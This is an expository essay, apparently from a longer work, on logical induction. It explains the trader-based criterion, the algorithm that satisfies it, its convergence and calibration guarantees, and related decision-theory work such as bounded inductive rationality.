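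A trader can exploit prices without holding a share that pays out. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, spending 5 dollars. Once "A or B" appears in D_n, the shares are worth at least 10 dollars in every plausible world, and the trader can repeat the purchase as long as the prices stay the same. A trader can also exploit prices through gains in a single plausible world. If the price of an undecided sentence starts at 50 cents and halves every day, a trader who buys one share a day spends less than a dollar in total, but the shares would be worth more and more if the sentence were true.

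### The logical induction criterion

A sequence of prices satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if a program can compute it and no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Unlike de Finetti's test, the criterion covers only traders with limited computing time, and it allows them to win as long as their winnings stay below some limit.

The criterion therefore doesn't constrain the prices on any particular day. Someone could replace a logical inductor's first thousand days of prices with arbitrary numbers, and the result would still be a logical inductor. If a trader exploited the altered prices, a second trader could store those thousand days of altered prices, copy the first trader's later trades and exploit the original prices. The difference in what the two traders gain or lose over those days is finite, so it doesn't affect whether their winnings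 are bounded.

The physicist Matt Leifer objected in a comment on Aaronson's post that the project addresses a pseudo-problem. In his reading, the Dutch book argument only requires a person to refuse bets she believes are certain to lose. A mathematician may then bet on the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, even if logic already settles it. Likewise, she must add the probabilities of A and B only if she believes they exclude each other. Another commenter replied that the problem of omniscience also arises from Cox's theorem, which derives the rules of probability without any bets, so rewording the betting argument doesn't remove it.

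Leifer's rule, like Hacking's, lets someone assign 99% to "this digit of pi is a 9" for one distant digit after another. The logical induction criterion rules this out because a trader could sell that person a share in the claim for 99 cents, wait for a proof to settle the digit, and then repeat the trade with a later digit. If only about a tenth of the digits are 9s, the trader's winnings grow without limit. Leifer accepts that the work on logical induction identifies conditions under which someone should reason inductively about mathematics, but denies that every rational person must meet them.

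### Why trades must vary continuously with prices

The formulas open to traders have one property that the theory can't do without. A small change in the prices changes the number of shares only slightly, with no sudden jumps. Garrabrant and colleagues explain the need for this with a sentence that refers to its own price:

"The price of this sentence today is below 50 cents."

The sentence is true if its price is below 50 cents and false otherwise, so a buyer at 49 cents gains 51 cents a share, and a seller at 50 cents or more gains at least 50 cents. A trader that could buy one share at any price below 50 cents and sell one at any other price would always make at least 50 cents. It could repeat the trade with a new sentence of this kind each time the deductive process had settled the last one. If the theory allowed such traders, no computable prices could satisfy the criterion.

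A continuous trader has to change from buying to selling gradually. It might buy one share at any price up to 49 cents, buy less as the price rises to 50 cents, then sell more until it sells one share at 51 cents or above. At 50 cents it doesn't trade, so the reasoner can set that price and lose nothing. The trader can make the change steeper, for example by fitting it between 49.9 and 50.1 cents, but there will always be a price in that range at which it doesn't trade. In effect, the trader can distinguish prices only to a finite precision.

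This also determines how a logical inductor prices such sentences. One example is "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents", which has a new version for each day. If the price kept returning to 70 cents, the sentence would be true on those days and a buyer would gain 30 cents each time. If it kept returning to 90 cents, the sentence would be false on those days and a seller would gain 90 cents each time. The price must therefore approach 80 cents as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a person whose friend will read her beliefs with a precise brain scanner at ten o'clock tomorrow. The friend asks how likely she is to give this same claim a probability below 80% then. If she becomes confident that she will, her probability rises above 80% and the claim becomes false. She ends up so close to 80% that she can't tell whether the scanner will show her above or below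 it.

### Finding prices that defeat one trader

The algorithm that produces a logical inductor has three parts, which Garrabrant and colleagues call MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm. MarketMaker handles a single trader. Each day, it receives the trader's formula before setting the prices, so it can calculate how many shares the trader would buy at any prices.

It looks for prices at which the trader can't gain. Given a trial list of prices V, let T(V)[φ] be the number of shares in φ that the trader would buy at those prices. The price-adjustment map raises the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, within the range from 0 to 1:

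$$\text{new price of }\phi=\max\bigl(0,\ \min\bigl(1,\ V(\phi)+T(V)[\phi]\bigr)\bigr)$$

Adding a number of shares to a price makes no economic sense, as Garrabrant and colleagues admit, but it works. If the map leaves a list of prices unchanged, then for each sentence the trader either doesn't trade, buys at a price of 1, or sells at a price of 0. None of these can make money in any world, because a share is never worth more than 1 or less than 0.

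Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a list exists. Under the theorem, any continuous map from a solid cube of any dimension into itself leaves at least one point where it was. The possible prices for m sentences form an m-dimensional cube with sides from 0 to 1, and the map on these prices is continuous because the trader's formula is continuous.

Consider one sentence with price p and two traders. The first buys 2(0.7 − p) shares and the second buys 0.4 − p, where a negative number means a sale. Together they buy

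$$2(0.7-p)+(0.4-p)=1.8-3p$$

shares, which is zero at p = 0.6. At that price the first trader buys 0.2 of a share and the second sells 0.2. If the sentence is true, the first gains 0.08 and the second loses 0.08. If it is false, the second gains 0.12 and the first loses 0.12. The pair as a whole gains nothing in either case.

In this example, the map sends a price p to 1.8 − 2p, cut off at 0 and 1, and leaves 0.6 unchanged. But repeating the adjustment doesn't lead to 0.6 from other prices. Starting at 0.5, it gives 0.8, then 0.2, and then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a suitable price exists but doesn't provide a way to find it.

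MarketMaker therefore searches through all finite lists of sentences with rational prices, and stops at the first list on which the trader's gain on day n is at most 2^−n in every world. The limit can't be zero, because the only suitable price may be irrational. For example, a trader who buys 1 − 2p² shares of a sentence at price p stops buying only when p is 1/√2. But since the trader's gain varies continuously with the prices, rational prices close enough to the fixed point always keep the gain within 2^−n.

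With the two traders above, any price from about 0.35 to 0.80 would be acceptable on day 1, when the tolerance is one half. On day 10, the price would have to lie between about 0.5992 and 0.6005. Over all days, the trader gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1, so it can't exploit the prices.

MarketMaker uses no logic. It considers every world, including those that the proofs have ruled out, and it does not use D_n. Logical relations affect the prices only through the trades. For example, if A has price p and "not not A" has price q, the trader that compares them buys q − p shares of A and p − q shares of "not not A", so the map swaps the two prices. The map leaves the prices unchanged exactly when they are equal, as logic requires them to be.

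### Budgets, and a firm that combines all traders

MarketMaker could try to defeat many traders at once by treating their combined trades as those of a single trader, but a poor trader's losses could then hide a good trader's winnings. If one trader makes a dollar a day and another loses a dollar a day, their combined profit is zero, even though the first is exploiting the prices.

Budgeter prevents this by limiting what each trader can lose. Given a budget b, it checks the trader's net worth in every plausible world, and it multiplies the day's trades by

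$$\min_{W}\ \frac{1}{\max\left(1,\ \dfrac{\text{loss in } W \text{ from today's trades}}{b+\text{net worth in } W \text{ so far}}\right)}$$

where the minimum is over the worlds plausible that day. Suppose the budget is 1 and a trader is down 0.4 in some plausible world. If today's trades would cost it another 1.2 there, Budgeter halves them, and the trader ends the day down exactly 1 in that world. From the next day on, Budgeter blocks all its trades, even if a proof later rules that world out. It never interferes with a trader whose losses stay below b in every plausible world. If a trader exploits the prices, its losses have a limit, so with a large enough budget it makes exactly the same trades as before.

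Budgeter also uses the proofs, since D_n determines which worlds are plausible. Suppose the two traders from the example each have a budget of 1 and trade in a new sentence every day, and each sentence is true and has a proof by the next day. The price starts at 0.6, and the second trader loses 0.08 a day. After twelve days it has lost 0.96, so on the thirteenth day it can lose only another 0.04, after which it can no longer trade. Only the first trader remains, and the price rises to 0.7, where that trader stops buying.

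Suppose a third trader, which buys 1 − p shares, joins on day 14. The price rises to 0.8, and the first trader sells 0.2 of a share and loses 0.04 each day. Its budget of 1 and earlier winnings of 1 last fifty days. After that, only the third trader remains, and the price is 1. The prices now reflect that these sentences are always true, because every trader that bet against them has run out of money.

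The logical inductor does not apply Bayes' theorem at any step. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) acknowledges that the way it updates its beliefs is not very transparent, and that there may be a more principled account of how each new proof should change the probabilities.

TradingFirm combines all efficiently computable traders into one. To list them, it goes through all pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day n, it runs the program for at most the number of steps the polynomial allows, and if the program hasn't produced a valid formula by then, that trader makes no trade that day. Every efficiently computable trader appears on this list.

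On day n, only the first n traders on the list take part. Nobody knows in advance how much a successful trader will need to risk, so TradingFirm includes each trader with every budget 1, 2, 3 and so on. It gives the kth trader with budget b a weight of 2^−k−b, and its own trades on day n are

$$F_n=\sum_{k\le n}\ \sum_{b\ge 1} 2^{-k-b}\,B_n^{k,b}$$

where B_n^{k,b} stands for the trades of the kth trader after Budgeter has limited them to budget b. The sum has infinitely many terms, but a program can still calculate it. Over n days each trader can lose only so much at any possible prices, and all budgets above that amount lead to the same trades.

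The algorithm takes two steps on each day n. TradingFirm produces its combined formula from the prices of the previous days, and MarketMaker then finds prices at which this formula gains at most 2^−n.

### Why no efficient trader wins

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the resulting prices satisfy the criterion by comparing two limits on the firm's net worth. MarketMaker keeps it below 1 in every world. The budgets keep it from falling below −2, because the trader with weight 2^−k−b can lose at most b, and these losses add up to

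$$\sum_{k\ge1}\sum_{b\ge1} b\,2^{-k-b}=2.$$

Suppose some efficiently computable trader, the kth on the list, exploits the prices while its losses stay below a budget b. Missing the first k − 1 days changes its net worth by only a finite amount, which a larger b can cover. The firm holds a fixed fraction, 2^(−k−b), of this trader's position, and its other positions together can lose at most 2. If the trader's winnings grow without limit, so do the firm's. But the firm's net worth never reaches 1, so no such trader exists.

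The argument also limits how much each trader can win. If X is the net worth of the kth trader with budget b, then 2^(−k−b)·X − 2 is less than 1, so X is less than 3·2^(k+b). With a budget of 5 dollars, the limit is 98,304 dollars for the tenth trader on the list and about 10^32 dollars for the hundredth. The guarantee is therefore very weak for any trader that isn't early on the list, and the order of the list is arbitrary.

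The proof shows that a single program can set prices that no efficient trader can exploit, even one that has the program's code. The program takes far longer to run than any of the traders, so none of them can calculate the day's prices in advance. It also sets those prices only after every trader has submitted its complete trading formula. Before logical induction, statisticians were already choosing forecasts to suit a known continuous betting rule, a method they called defensive forecasting.

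### Every logical inductor is a market

The algorithm shows that a market of budgeted traders can produce unexploitable prices. Conversely, for any unexploitable prices, however computed, some market of budgeted traders produces exactly the same prices.

Given such a sequence of prices and a budgeted trader T, we can add a second trader M that always takes the other side of T's trades. Their demands cancel at the given prices, so the market clears there. This would work for any prices, but M also needs a budget, and it loses whatever T gains. If T exploited the prices, M would run out of money however large its budget. T's own budget limits its losses, so if T can't exploit the prices, its gains must have an upper limit. M can then start with a budget above that limit and never run out.

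If M only cancels T's trades, the market clears at every price. To make P_t, the given price for day t, the only clearing price, M can also buy P_t − p shares when the price is p. Total demand is then P_t − p, which is zero only at P_t. The extra trade is zero at that price, so it adds no risk. The same argument works for all efficiently computable traders combined. Each trader's gains are bounded, so their weights can shrink fast enough to keep the combined gains finite, and M can cover them with a finite budget.

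The argument shows that, apart from the budgets, two logical inductors can differ only in M, the one trader that shares the market with all the efficient ones. Computing M's trades requires the prices those trades produce, so M may be as slow to compute as the logical inductor itself. The theorem doesn't show that every logical inductor works internally like a market.

### Running the algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues don't state a running time for their algorithm, because that depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. It is far too slow for practical use whatever the order. Suppose the traders deal in only ten sentences and MarketMaker tries only prices in whole cents. There are 101^10, or about 10^20, possible lists of prices, and each may need checking in 2^10 worlds, or about 10^23 calculations for a single day. The tolerance halves every day, so the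 fractions have to become finer, and new traders bring in new sentences, which multiply the numbers of price lists and worlds.

Budgeter adds to the computing time. MarketMaker needs a formula for how a budgeted trader would respond to any prices, so Budgeter has to output a formula rather than a number of shares. This new formula contains the trader's original formula once for each plausible world, and the number of these worlds can double with every additional basic sentence. A more efficient search than MarketMaker's could save time in many cases, but computer scientists know of no method that always finds approximate fixed points quickly.

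The algorithm can run on very small examples. Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python* is a direct implementation that favours simplicity over speed. The user supplies a new trader with each update, because going through all possible programs would make even a simple test impractical. The code then finds prices that defeat the traders supplied so far. The guarantee therefore covers only those traders, and a run with a finite list of them doesn't produce a logical inductor.

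The sample output shows that prices from the first few days mean little. After one update, "the sky is blue" has a price of 1, and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" has a price of 0. A bettor who sells half a share of the first and buys half a share of the second makes at least 0.5 whatever colour the sky is. A true logical inductor may also start with such prices, because the criterion requires only that no efficient trader can go on profiting from them forever.

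## How accurate a logical inductor becomes, and how fast

A logical inductor may start with absurd prices, so its guarantees concern what happens over many days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove dozens of these guarantees, mostly by contradiction. They suppose that the prices lack some desirable property, then describe an efficiently computable trader that could exploit them. The logical induction criterion rules out such exploitation, so the prices must have the property. In the informal proof sketches, the trader switches abruptly between buying and selling, whereas in the full proofs it shifts gradually over a narrow range of prices.

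### Where prices end up

The price of every sentence converges. If a price instead kept falling below 40 cents and then rising above 60 cents, a trader could buy a share below 40 cents, sell it above 60, and make more than 20 cents on every swing. It wouldn't need to predict the swings, because one of the efficiently computable traders has these two prices written into its program. It must hold at most one share at a time. If it bought 10 shares before the first rise, 100 before the second and 1,000 before the third, its possible losses would grow without limit along with its profits, and it would no longer count as exploiting the prices.

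The limiting prices are coherent. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and the prices settle at 30 cents for A, 30 cents for B and 70 cents for "A or B". Once the deductive process has shown that A and B exclude each other, a trader can sell one share in "A or B" and buy one share each in A and B every day. The payoffs cancel in every plausible world, so the trader makes 10 cents each time. Other traders could similarly profit by buying any theorem whose price settled below 1, or selling any refutable sentence whose price settled above 0.

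### Theorems before their proofs

Demski's 2012 method also assigns probabilities that become coherent in the limit. Logical inductors improve on it mainly in the period before proofs are found. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a slow program prg that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms can't prove this for all inputs. Each single case, "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2", can be proved by running the program on n. That may take until long after day n, but the sentence itself can be written down quickly.

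If a program can list a sequence of theorems in polynomial time, a logical inductor's price for the nth theorem on day n tends to 1, however long the proofs are. Suppose a trader buys a share when the nth theorem costs less than 90 cents on day n, waits for the proof, collects a dollar and starts again. It has only one share at risk at any time and makes more than 10 cents in each round. If the price were below 90 cents on infinitely many days, the trader's gains would have no limit, which the definition of a logical inductor rules out.

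Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematicians G. H. Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan. Ramanujan produced formulas without proofs, and Hardy checked them rigorously. Once enough had turned out correct, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before proving it.

Pairing the nth sentence with the nth day is arbitrary. A program that can list a sequence quickly can also list its odd-numbered and even-numbered sentences separately, so the guarantee covers two new sentences a day. By the same reasoning, it covers the sentence numbered n² on day n, or any other polynomial in n. A further theorem ensures that the prices stay accurate afterwards. The furthest that the price of the nth theorem falls below 1, on day n or any later day, tends to 0 as n grows.

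The older standard of inductive coherence also required high probabilities for theorms on such a list. Logical inductors meet that standard, and their prices also come to reflect many other logical relations between sentences. Suppose a program can list groups of seven sentences, and the axioms imply that exactly three in each group are true, but it is hard to work out which three. The seven prices for the nth group must then add up to nearly 3 on day n. If the total stayed at 2.8, a trader could buy one share in each of the seven, wait until every plausible world had exactly three true sentences in the group, and make 20 cents. Individual prices can still rise and fall as new proofs arrive, as long as the total stays close to 3.

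### Ten percent for a digit of pi

Some claims of the form "this digit of pi is a 7" are true and others are false, and nobody knows a fast way to list the true ones as the digits get more remote. Garrabrant and colleagues define pseudorandom sequences for such cases. A sequence of provable or refutable sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every fast rule that picks infinitely many of them, the fraction of picks that are true approaches p. The rule may use the market's own prices, as long as its choices vary continuously with them.

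On a sequence of this kind, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to p. Suppose p is 10% and the price keeps dropping below 8 cents. "Pick the sentences that cost less than 8 cents" is one of the rules in the definition, so in the long run a tenth of its picks are true. A trader that follows the rule spends less than 80 cents on ten shares and collects a dollar on average. The answers may take a very long time to arrive, so the trader can't wait for each one before making the next bet. Instead, it can spread a dollar thinly over a long run of picks, wait for all the answers, and then do the same with another dollar.

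Savage's probability of 10% for a remote digit of pi therefore follows if no fast rule can predict the digits. Most mathematicians would expect that no such rule exists, but nobody has proved it. The inductor's probability for any single claim about a digit's value stays near 10% only until someone computes the digit, and then goes to 0 or 1.

### Calibration and the clusters example

Logical inductors are also calibrated. Among the sentences in an efficiently listed sequence, some have a price near 80 cents on day n, where n is the sentence's position in the list. If the fraction of these sentences that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. If it converged to 90%, a trader could again spread a dollar over many shares at 80 cents and collect about 90 cents per share on average.

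Calibration alone is easy to fake. A reasoner who knows that four statements are true and a fifth is false can assign 80% to all five. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger property, which they call unbiasedness. It concerns the average error

$$\frac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i\,\bigl(P_i(\phi_i)-t_i\bigr)}{\sum_{i\le n} w_i}$$

where P_i(φ_i) is the price of the ith sentence on day i, t_i is 1 if that sentence is a theorem and 0 if it is refutable, and w_i is the weight, between 0 and 1, that some fast rule gives it. The total weight must grow without limit. If the average error settles down, it settles at 0, whatever the rule. A reasoner who faked her calibration would fail this test, because a rule that picked out only the statements she knew to be true would show an average error of −0.2.

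When the average error doesn't converge, the theorem guarantees only that it comes arbitrarily close to 0 again and again. In between, the inductor's record can look very poor, as Garrabrant and colleagues show with an example they call clusters. They arrange sentences in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each group are all true if a certain digit of pi is even and all false if it is odd, and the digits are too remote to compute in time. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should give every sentence a probability of 50%.

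Each new group is about nine times as large as all the earlier groups together, so its truth value dominates the record. If the digits happened to alternate between even and odd, the record would look like this:

| Group completed | Sentences so far | True so far | Fraction true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 (false) | 11 | 1 | 9% |
| 3 (true) | 111 | 101 | 91% |
| 4 (false) | 1,111 | 101 | 9% |
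| 5 (true) | 11,111 | 10,101 | 91% |

The reasoner has said 50% every time, and at the end of each group about nine tenths of the sentences so far have had the same answer. The fraction of true sentences swings between 9% and 91%, and she looks calibrated only around the days when it passes through 50%. No trader can profit from these swings without predicting the digits. Spreading a dollar over a thousand sentences doesn't reduce the risk if they all belong to the same group, because the thousand bets win or lose together.

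The guarantee is stronger when a rule picks sentences far enough apart that a fast program can determine whether each one is true before the rule picks the next. The average error over these sentences then tends to 0, even if the fraction of true sentences never converges.

A trader can enforce this by adjusting the size of its bets to its winnings. In the simplest case, the proof that settles each sentence also arrives before the next pick. Suppose shares in the sentences are underpriced, so that for arbitrarily large n, the average gain per share over the first n picks is 10 cents. The trader starts with a dollar and each time buys 0.05 shares for every dollar it has. It can never lose more than its first dollar, because its bets shrink as it loses. If a share gains x dollars, the trader's wealth is multiplied by 1 + 0.05x, and the logarithm of this factor is at least 0.05x − 0.0025x².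 After n picks with an average gain of 0.1, its wealth is at least e^(0.0025n) dollars, which is about 22,000 dollars for n = 4,000.

The clusters don't satisfy the earlier definition of a pseudorandom sequence, because their fraction of true sentences never converges. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a version of the result that considers only patient rules, which put a bounded total weight on the sentences that come up while an answer is still pending, and so can't put a thousand bets on one group. If no patient rule can predict the digits, the probability that a logical inductor assigns to the nth sentence in the clusters tends to 1/2. Its probabilities for the clusters therefore become sensible, although its record looks badly calibrated at the end of every group.

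### Statements the axioms never settle

If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the price fell to 0, a trader could exploit it by buying one share below 1/2, another below 1/4, and so on, as in the earlier example of a halving price.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a sentence's limiting price stays at least C·2^(−κ) away from 0 and 1, where C is a positive constant and κ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence. The bound is weaker for more complicated sentences, and for one with a 100-bit program it is only about C·10^(−30). It applies only to the limit, so the price on any single day may be 0 or 1.

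A theory can have infinitely many axioms, as standard set theory does. If a reasoner gave each axiom an independent 50% chance, the probability that all hold would be 0. A logical inductor's limiting prices instead give positive probability to every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list.

This also allows a logical inductor to learn from observations. One can add symbols that the axioms don't mention and use them to record, for example, a series of coin tosses. The usual ideal for predicting such a series is Ray Solomonoff and others' universal semimeasure, which mixes the predictions of all programs and gives shorter programs more weight. No program can compute it. A logical inductor's limiting prices give every finite record at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the universal semimeasure gives it. The universal semimeasure has no such lower bound relative to the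 limiting prices.

A reasoner that used these limiting prices from the first day would, surprisingly, be exploitable. A trader could build a chain of statements about the tosses by repeatedly adding whichever result, heads or tails, made the whole chain less probable. The price would at least halve with each addition, so the trader could buy one share of the chain at every length for at most a dollar in total, and its gains would be unlimited in the world where the whole chain is true. This strategy fails against an actual logical inductor because the trader would have to build its chain from each day's prices, which a program can compute. A program could then list the chain too, so the chain's limiting probability would stay above some positive number.

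In the limit, a logical inductor assigns a probability strictly between 0 and 1 to any statement that its axioms neither prove nor disprove. Some true universal claims are among these statements, so their probabilities never converge to 1, a sacrifice that Garrabrant and colleagues justify by Sawin and Demski's theorem. One such claim is that the axioms of arithmetic are consistent. Suppose they are, and let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. The probability assigned on day n to "no proof of a contradiction has f(n) symbols or fewer" tends to 1 as n grows, but the probability of "no proof of a contradiction exists" stays below 1 even in the limit. Similarly, if a program runs forever and the axioms can't prove that it does, the probability assigned on day n to "it halts within f(n) steps" tends to 0, while the probability of "it halts eventually" stays above 0 even in the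 limit.

A crude method could match the first result by assuming that every theory is consistent until it finds a contradiction, but it would be wrong about each inconsistent theory until then. A logical inductor can learn to recognize inconsistent theories before finding their contradictions. If a program can efficiently list inconsistent theories, the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to "the nth theory is inconsistent" tends to 1, even if the shortest contradictions are extremely long.

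### New axioms and false suppositions

The price of A given B is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B. On early days this ratio can exceed 1, which no probability can. If "A and B" costs 12 cents and B costs 1 cent, for example, the ratio is 12. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore cap it at 1. They prove that these conditional prices, taken over all days, form a logical inductor for the original axioms plus B. This means one can start with a logical inductor that has no axioms of arithmetic and add them by conditioning on one more each day.

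A trader can turn any bet at conditional prices into a bet at ordinary prices. If the price of A given B is 60 cents, the trader buys one share in "A and B" and sells 0.6 of a share in B. Together, the two trades cost nothing. If B is true, the trader gains 40 cents when A is true and loses 60 cents when A is false. If B is false, it neither gains nor loses. A trader that exploited the conditional prices could therefore exploit the ordinary prices too.

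It is less clear what happens if B is false. Mathematicians can discuss what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, even though Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. They might say that some elliptic curves would lack a property called modularity. Garrabrant and colleagues call the ability of logical inductors to answer such questions "interesting but unclear".

Conditioning on a false statement works well while the statement is still hard to refute. Suppose a remote digit of pi is a 4. If the digits are unpredictable, then before anyone computes this one, "it is a 7" and "it is a 7 and it is odd" are each priced at about 10 cents. The conditional price of "it is odd" given "it is a 7" is the ratio of the second price to the first, so it is close to $1, as it should be.

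After B is refuted, its price tends to 0 and may reach it. If it reaches 0, Garrabrant and colleagues set the price of every statement conditional on B to 1. On the supposition that Fermat's last theorem is false, "some elliptic curve is not modular" and "every elliptic curve is modular" would then both have a price of 1. One proposed remedy is to take the limit of the ratio over only the days on which B still has a positive price. But both prices in the ratio shrink towards 0, and no theorem guarantees that the limit exists. The theorem about conditioning doesn't help either. Once the deductive process has refuted B, no world is plausible under the axioms plus B, so no trader counts as exploiting any prices, even random ones.

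### Estimates of its own prices

A program computes the prices, so statements about them are statements of arithmetic, and the market can price those too. Take the statement "on day n, the price of the nth sentence is between 0.6 and 0.8". If the actual price is clearly inside this range, the statement's own price on the same day must be close to 1, and if it is clearly outside, close to 0. Both the error and the margin that counts as "clearly" shrink to 0 as n grows. If the error didn't shrink, a trader could profit by looking at the day's price, betting accordingly, and waiting for the deductive process to confirm the result by running the market's program. When a price is very close to a threshold, which side it falls on remains uncertain, and this is how logical inductors avoid the paradox of a sentence that refers to its own price.

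A logical inductor also has expectations about its future prices. A trader can approximate a contract that pays out a future price by buying a tenth of a share in each of the statements "the price will be above 0", "above 10 cents", "above 20 cents", up to "above 90 cents". If the future price is 47 cents, five of these statements are true and the contract pays 50 cents. Smaller steps between the statements, with proportionally smaller shares in each, make the approximation more precise. The cost of the contract today is the logical inductor's expectation of the future price.

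A statement's price today must approach its expected future price. Suppose a statement costs 50 cents today, but the contract on its price next month costs 70 cents. A trader could buy the statement, sell the contract, and keep the 20-cent difference. Next month it could sell the statement at its new price, which would cover what it owed on the contract. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this convergence for any sequence of statements that a program can list efficiently, and for any later day that is not too hard to calculate. A logical inductor can therefore expect a price to change, but in the long run the average change it expects approaches zero.

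Their theorem on self-trust concerns what a logical inductor would conclude from learning its own future estimate. Roughly, it states that

$$E_{\text{now}}\bigl(\phi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\phi) > p\bigr) \gtrsim p$$

where the left-hand side is the present estimate for φ on the supposition that its later price is above p. A logical inductor may think a statement unlikely, but on the supposition that it will later give it more than 95%, it must already give it at least about 95%. Otherwise a trader could buy that conditional bet for, say, 80 cents, and sell the share later for more than 95 cents if the condition came true.

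The inequality uses a gradual condition instead of an exact cut-off because the exact version fails for paradoxical sentences. One example is the sentence "my price next month will be below 50 cents". If its price will be 50 cents or more, the sentence is false, and a logical inductor supposing this should give it a probability near 0. If the inductor supposes instead that the price will be extremely close to 50 cents, the right probability is about 50%.

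### How long it takes

None of these theorems bounds the error on a given day. When a price "tends to 1", it eventually stays above 99%, but the theorem doesn't specify when. The limits on traders' winnings in Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm give only a very weak bound. The trader that buys listed theorems below 90 cents needs a budget of only one dollar. If it is tenth on the algorithm's list, it can win at most 6,144 dollars, and since it makes more than 10 cents a round, it can play at most 61,440 rounds. If it is hundredth, the limit is about 8 × 10^31 rounds. Each round lasts until a proof arrives, and in the meantime the trader ignores all other underpriced theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that they chose their traders to make the proofs easy, and that a cleverer trader would correct such prices sooner.

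A logical inductor's guarantees apply to long sequences of questions, which limits their use to anyone who wants an estimate about a single question by a certain date. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, presents logical induction as one answer to the problem of logical uncertainty and suggests using it in games between programs that can read each other's code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. A program that has not yet found a proof could instead use a logical inductor's price for "the other program cooperates". Levine notes that this gives a program with limited computing power a precise way to update its confidence while it searches for proofs. But the guarantees would cover only a long series of opponents. If a program could efficiently list opponents that all provably cooperate, the price of cooperation would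 tend to 1 along the list. For a single encounter with an unfamiliar program, the theory allows any price.

Better analysis can't remove this problem entirely, because no computable rate of convergence holds for all sentences. Suppose a program could calculate, for every sentence, a day after which the sentence's price stays above 2/3 if the sentence is a theorem. For any sentence A, we could calculate this day for both A and "not A", then run the logical inductor past both days until one of the two prices was 2/3 or less. This would eventually happen, because the limiting prices of A and "not A" add up to 1. We would answer "no" if the price of A was 2/3 or less, since A then couldn't be a theorem, and "yes" otherwise, since "not A" then couldn't be a theorem. This procedure would always give an answer, with "yes" for every theorem and "no" for every refutable sentence, which no program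 can do.

The argument uses only two facts about logical inductors, that a program can compute their prices and that the prices are coherent in the limit. It therefore also applies to Demski's 2012 method and to any future method with these two properties. It doesn't rule out a known rate for some particular list of sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how long a logical inductor computes each day and how quickly its prices converge, but they leave the size of this trade-off as an open problem.

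"Logical Induction" concedes most of the practical objections to its algorithm, which it calls "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It accepts that readers may disagree about how well the algorithm achieves a goal that it reaches only in the limit or with slowly vanishing errors. The paper defends the theory on the grounds that so many properties follow from one condition, much as the rules of probability follow from the ban on Dutch books. That is good evidence that the condition captures something important about reasoning with limited computation, but not that any particular probability the algorithm assigns is accurate.

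The algorithm also can't put more computation into the sentence on which a decision depends. Someone offered Savage's bet on a digit of pi would think about that digit and stop when further thought was no longer worth the effort. A logical inductor works through an ever longer list of sentences in a fixed order, whether or not anyone needs their probabilities.

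## Agents that bid for decisions

An agent can use a logical inductor's prices to estimate the expected reward of each action, conditional on taking it, and choose the action with the highest estimate. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that this method can fail even in a choice between 5 dollars and 10. Suppose one trader holds most of the market's money and uses it to push the expected reward conditional on taking the 10 dollars below 5. The agent then takes the 5 dollars. Bets conditional on taking the 10 are void, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round. The market never corrects the price, because nobody sees what taking the 10 dollars would have paid.

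The agent could also occasionally take each action at random. Garrabrant objects that even rare random actions could be disastrous, and that a random action may have different effects from a deliberate one. In his example, the agent gets a reward for taking the 10, and a much bigger one if a predictor expects it to take the 5. The predictor can't foresee the random choices, so in those rounds taking the 10 earns a larger reward whatever the prediction was. The agent learns to take the 10 almost every time, the predictor comes to expect this, and the agent misses the bigger reward.

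*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) evaluates an agent by its decisions instead of by its prices for statements. In each round, the agent sees a finite list of options, picks one, states an estimate of the reward it will get, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define what reward the other options would have given.

Leaving those rewards undefined avoids a paradox. Suppose an agent must choose between a sure option, which gives a reward of 0.5, and a risky option, which gives 1 if the agent's own program, run on this problem, chooses the sure option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact would know its choice in advance. If it was going to choose the sure option, the risky option would be worth 1, and if it was going to choose the risky option, that option would be worth 0. So no agent can always know and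 choose the better option.

### Estimates and promises

The theory compares the agent with a class of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. In each round, each hypothesis outputs a recommended option and a promised reward for taking it. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions.

It must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. If e_t is its estimate in round t and r_t the reward it receives, then

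$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t\le T}(e_t-r_t)\le 0.$$

It must also have a reason for ignoring any hypothesis that keeps promising more than it expects. The agent rejects a hypothesis in round t if the promise h_t is higher than e_t. It tests the hypothesis by taking the recommended option, and M is the set of rounds it counts as tests. The hypothesis's record after T rounds is

$$\sum_{t\in M,\ t\le T}(r_t-h_t).$$

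If the agent rejects the hypothesis in infinitely many rounds, the record in those rounds must fall towards minus infinity. Each test changes the record by at most 1, so the agent must keep testing forever.

An agent can easily meet either condition alone. If it always estimates 0, it never overestimates, and if it always estimates 1, no hypothesis can promise more than its estimate. To meet both conditions, the agent must earn the rewards that reliable hypotheses promise.

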